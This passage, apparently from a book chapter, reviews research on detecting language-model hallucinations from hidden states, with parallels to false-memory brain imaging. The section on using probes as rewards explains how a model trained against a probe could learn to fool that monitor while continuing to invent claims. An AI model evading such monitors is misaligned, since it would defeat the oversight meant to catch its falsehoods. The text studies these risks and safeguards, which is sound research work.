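A model also has to use its search tool at the right time. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes training a model to decide when to search instead of defaulting to "I don't know". To do this, the model must detect that it lacks the answer. If the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" seems familiar enough, the model may describe it from memory without searching. A program could avoid this by looking up every name before the model answers, but many of those searches would be unnecessary.

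## Detecting false recall from a model's internal states

A program could avoid most of the unnecessary searches if the model's hidden states showed which names were doubtful. Neuroscientists have looked for a similar signal in people by comparing brain activity during true and false memories.

### True and false memories in the brain

When people remember something they saw or heard, some of the sensory brain areas that responded to the original become active again. A false memory has no original, so these areas might respond less. Slotnick and Schacter (2004) tested this in *A sensory signature that distinguishes true from false memories*. People studied abstract shapes, then took a recognition test in a brain scanner. Some of the new shapes closely resembled studied ones, and people often said they had seen these before. Brain areas that handle later stages of vision responded much the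 same during true and false recognition, but areas that handle the earliest stages responded more to shapes people had studied.

In 2001 Cabeza and colleagues reported a similar mixture in an experiment with word lists. The hippocampus was about equally active for studied words and lures, while part of the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus was more active for studied words.

These results are averages over many trials, and judging a single memory is much harder. Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010), in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states and past experience*, trained classifiers on brain scans of people looking at faces they had seen before and at new ones. The classifiers could usually detect whether a person thought they had seen a face before. They did poorly at distinguishing previously seen faces from new ones when the person had judged both the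 same way. Schacter and Loftus reviewed such work in *Memory and law* (2013) and concluded that brain imaging was not ready to settle whether a particular witness's memory was true.

### Labelling the inventions in long answers

Hidden states are easier to study than brains because researchers can record them exactly and collect as many examples as they can label. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) uses hidden states to find false details in long answers, where the same sentence often contains both true and false claims.

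The researchers gave models thousands of prompts about medicine, law, famous people, scientific research and other subjects, asking for as many specific names, dates and places as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for them, and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

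These labels cover much more than nonexistent things. Dates, people and organisations were the most common entities. A wrong birth year for a real person counted as a hallucination, and so did a real but obscure entity that Claude could not verify.

The probe gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity:

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the token's hidden state about 95% of the way through the layers, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The probe is linear, so it measures how far the hidden state points in one direction. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

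The labels apply to whole entities, but the error may be in a single token, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002". Obeso and colleagues first trained the probe on every token, then gradually shifted the training to the highest-scoring token in each entity. By the end, only one token in a false entity needed a high score, but every token in a true entity needed a low one. In a second version, they also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that can change the model's hidden states to make them easier for the probe to classify.

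The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. As before, the score is how often a method ranks a random hallucinated entity as more suspicious than a random supported one.

| Method | Long answers | Medical answers | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes had seen no examples from the medical test during training. They also ranked wrong answers to mathematics problems above right ones fairly well (0.86 for the linear probe), although those answers contained no entities to check. Asking models whether sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination gave scores of only 0.58 to 0.68. The hidden states evidently held information that the models' replies did not convey, like the early visual activity of people who called both kinds of shape old.

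### What a score of 0.90 means in practice

A detector with a score of 0.90 can still raise many false alarms. The probe with adapters catches 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that also flags 10% of supported ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.9, which matches the Rice students' d′ for telling words they had heard from weakly related ones.

The value of a flag also depends on how common hallucinated entities are. If π is their share of all entities, then

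share of flags that are correct = 0.72π / [0.72π + 0.10(1 − π)].

| Hallucinated entities in 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 36 | 95 | 27% |
| 200 | 144 | 80 | 64% |
| 500 | 360 | 50 | 88% |

Suppose an answer mentions 60 entities, three of which are invented. The probe would flag about eight, of which about two would be inventions. A reader who saw eight warnings, most of them mistaken, might soon ignore them. But a program that searched for those eight names instead of all 60 would avoid most of the searches and still find two of the three inventions. As models become more accurate, a larger share of the same probe's warnings will be false alarms.

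Errors in the labels make these figures approximate. To measure the errors, Obeso and colleagues rephrased Wikipedia passages, inserted 904 false details and ran the labelling procedure on the result. It caught 80.6% of the false details, but it also flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. At those rates, if fewer than about one entity in six were wrong, most entities labelled "hallucinated" would be correct. Small models pressed for obscure details may well get more than one in six wrong, but a more accurate model might not. In a separate check, a human agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels.

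Claude also sometimes labelled text that did not appear in the answer. The researchers discarded any label whose text did not match the answer word for word.

### Other models and other kinds of error

A probe on one model can also check text from another. When Obeso and colleagues had each of five models read the others' answers, the probes usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of their scores on their own model's text. The reading model had not written the answers, so its hidden states could not contain traces of its own guessing and could only reflect how the text compared with what it had learned. Probes on larger models were better detectors, which would make sense if probes depend on the model's knowledge, although the larger models also had more adapter weights.

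Probes transfer less well between kinds of error. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Ji and colleagues could predict, before Llama 2 7B began to answer, whether it would hallucinate, with an average accuracy of 84% across 15 kinds of task. But a classifier trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering.

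Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found that probes failed to transfer even between the fields of a single reference. They trained separate probes on the author, title, year, venue and identifier of references that Qwen 2.5 32B had produced from memory. Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, which is close to chance. A probe trained to spot invented authors may therefore be useless for invented titles. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked about equally well on people, dates and organisations, probably because their training data included all three.

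### Stopping an answer when the probe fires

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to make a model abstain. While Llama 3.3 70B answered SimpleQA questions, a program checked the probe's score for each token. If any score was above 0.5, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with a reply such as "I don't know".

Without the probe, Llama attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With it, Llama attempted 19% and got 50% right. Out of every hundred questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, and right answers fell from about 21 to 10. If keeping a right answer counts as a hit and keeping a wrong one as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.8. The probe therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, rather than just making Llama answer less often, but it discarded more than half of the right answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large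 for ordinary use.

The probe did worse on SimpleQA than its near-perfect score on trivia had suggested. Unlike SimpleQA, the trivia test left out every question that the model got right on some of five attempts and wrong on others. Those questions are probably the hardest to judge.

### More complicated probes

A linear probe might miss patterns that do not lie along a single direction, so Liang and Wang (2025) replaced it with a small neural network in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*. On long answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, the ranking score rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%. The reported accuracy figures are also identical to the ranking scores, which would be an odd coincidence for two different measures.

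Later work found almost no benefit from a more complicated probe. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe on 12 combinations of models and datasets, and their scores never differed by more than 0.01. Better labels and more varied training examples seem likely to help more.

### Hallucination neurons

Other researchers have looked for the signal in individual neurons, the single numbers that a layer calculates on the way to updating the hidden state. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked models trivia questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a classifier to minimise

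prediction error + λ Σ|θⱼ|,

where θⱼ is the weight on neuron j. The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the classifier has to make do with few neurons.

Gao and colleagues detected false recall using fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons. With these neurons, they correctly classified 83% of new trivia answers from Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 68% using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Amplifying the selected neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a doubtful user and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general. In signal detection terms, amplifying them seems to lower the criterion for going along with a request rather than damage the model's memory.

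Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two small Google models. They could again predict errors from a few neurons, although scores for Gemma 3 4B ranged from 0.97 on biomedical questions to 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine. But 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in that model were strongly correlated with neurons they had not selected. When two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, the penalty keeps one and drops the other more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data also produced noticeably different sets of neurons. The selected neurons are therefore useful for predicting errors, but there is little reason to think that hallucination happens in those neurons specifically.

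Silencing the neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so the drop may have come from the model refusing more often, as the compliance theory would predict.

### Using probes as rewards

Developers could use probes to train a model as well as to monitor it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tried this on Gemma 3 12B, which fabricated the most of any model tested on the full PhantomBench. As the model writes, one probe finds checkable claims and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model is prompted separately to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the model's response, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as the reward.

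The researchers trained these probes to imitate the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Using the probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini directly would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model inventing less by itself. The corrections and retractions accounted for another 13. The remaining 35 came from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of its answer when the corrections and retractions were left in the text. The trained model's answers still averaged about 63 checkable claims, so its own improvement didn't come from writing less. But Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so any consistent mistake it made would have affected both.

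Training against a probe can also destroy its value as a monitor. Training changes hidden states, so a model could learn to represent its inventions the same way as facts while continuing to invent. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the new model's text, so changes to the new model's hidden states alone cannot raise its reward. According to Gemini, the corrections improved during training, which suggests that the model was not merely fooling the probes.

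This safeguard blocks only one form of evasion. The new model could still learn to write false claims that the frozen copy represents as true. Claims based on strong associations might work well, since they are hard to tell from facts even without such training. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might lead a model to evade the probes.

### Whether probes detect falsehood or a lack of recall

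A more basic objection follows from Cheang and colleagues' finding that hidden states mainly reflect recall, not truth. Their best probe on Llama 3 8B scored 0.93 on errors with weak associations but only 0.69 on errors with strong ones.

A high overall score can hide this weakness. Weakly associated errors made up 84% of Llama's mistakes in that study, and strongly associated ones made up 16%. A probe with those two scores would have an overall score of about

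0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89.

This is close to what Obeso and colleagues found, so their results are compatible with the objection. Training a probe on both kinds of error may also make it worse at detecting the easy kind. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on a mixture, scores on weakly associated errors fell from about 0.9 to 0.8.

On this view, probes should flag an arbitrary location for the Delta Air train crash but often miss a plausible title credited to a famous author. If a model learned about bixonimania from the fake studies, a probe should classify its description as ordinary recall, because the model is recalling its training data. Probes should also wrongly flag accurate statements about real things that rarely appear in the training data.

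### Evidence from things that do not exist

Gao and colleagues tested whether their neurons could detect false answers to questions about invented things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". Accuracy was 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B and 95.9% for Gemma 3 27B, but only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The high figures may overstate how well the method detects false recall. The only correct reply to such a question is to decline or to challenge the premise, so a classifier could do well just by telling answers from refusals, which anyone can do by reading them. Randomly chosen neurons also reached 81% for Mistral 7B.

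In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by looking at the hidden state before the model answered. They asked Gemma 2 2B fifty questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and fifty about real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer onwards. Yet when asked about a larger set of invented things, the model made up answers about 70% of the time.

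The test is easy because names like "Norlandia" look invented. The length of a name's vector before any layer processes it was enough to classify 83% of the names correctly. The model's internal activity also separated obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly (0.993). Like the "unknown" feature that Ferrando and colleagues found, the signal seems to measure how well the model knows something rather than whether the thing exists.

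Galeone and colleagues then tried to use the signal to change the model's answers. They took the difference between the average hidden states for real and invented things, which separated the two groups perfectly, and added it to the hidden state while the model was answering. The model refused less often and made things up more often. The direction that separates real from invented things was almost at right angles to the direction that produces refusals, so adding the first hardly moved the hidden state along the second.

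A direction partway between a detection direction and the refusal direction worked better. Steering along it made the model refuse 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of questions about more plausible inventions (for example, who signed the "Treaty of Valmora"). The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. A program can also read the probe and stop the answer itself, without steering, as Obeso and colleagues did.

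PhantomBench would be a harder test for all these detectors, because its names combine parts of real ones. Researchers could run a probe on models' descriptions of invented festivals and of real festivals that appear only a few times in Dolma. If the invented festivals scored clearly higher, the probe would be detecting something more specific than obscurity. If the scores overlapped, a high score would not justify telling the user that a festival doesn't exist, but it would still be a good reason to search for it.
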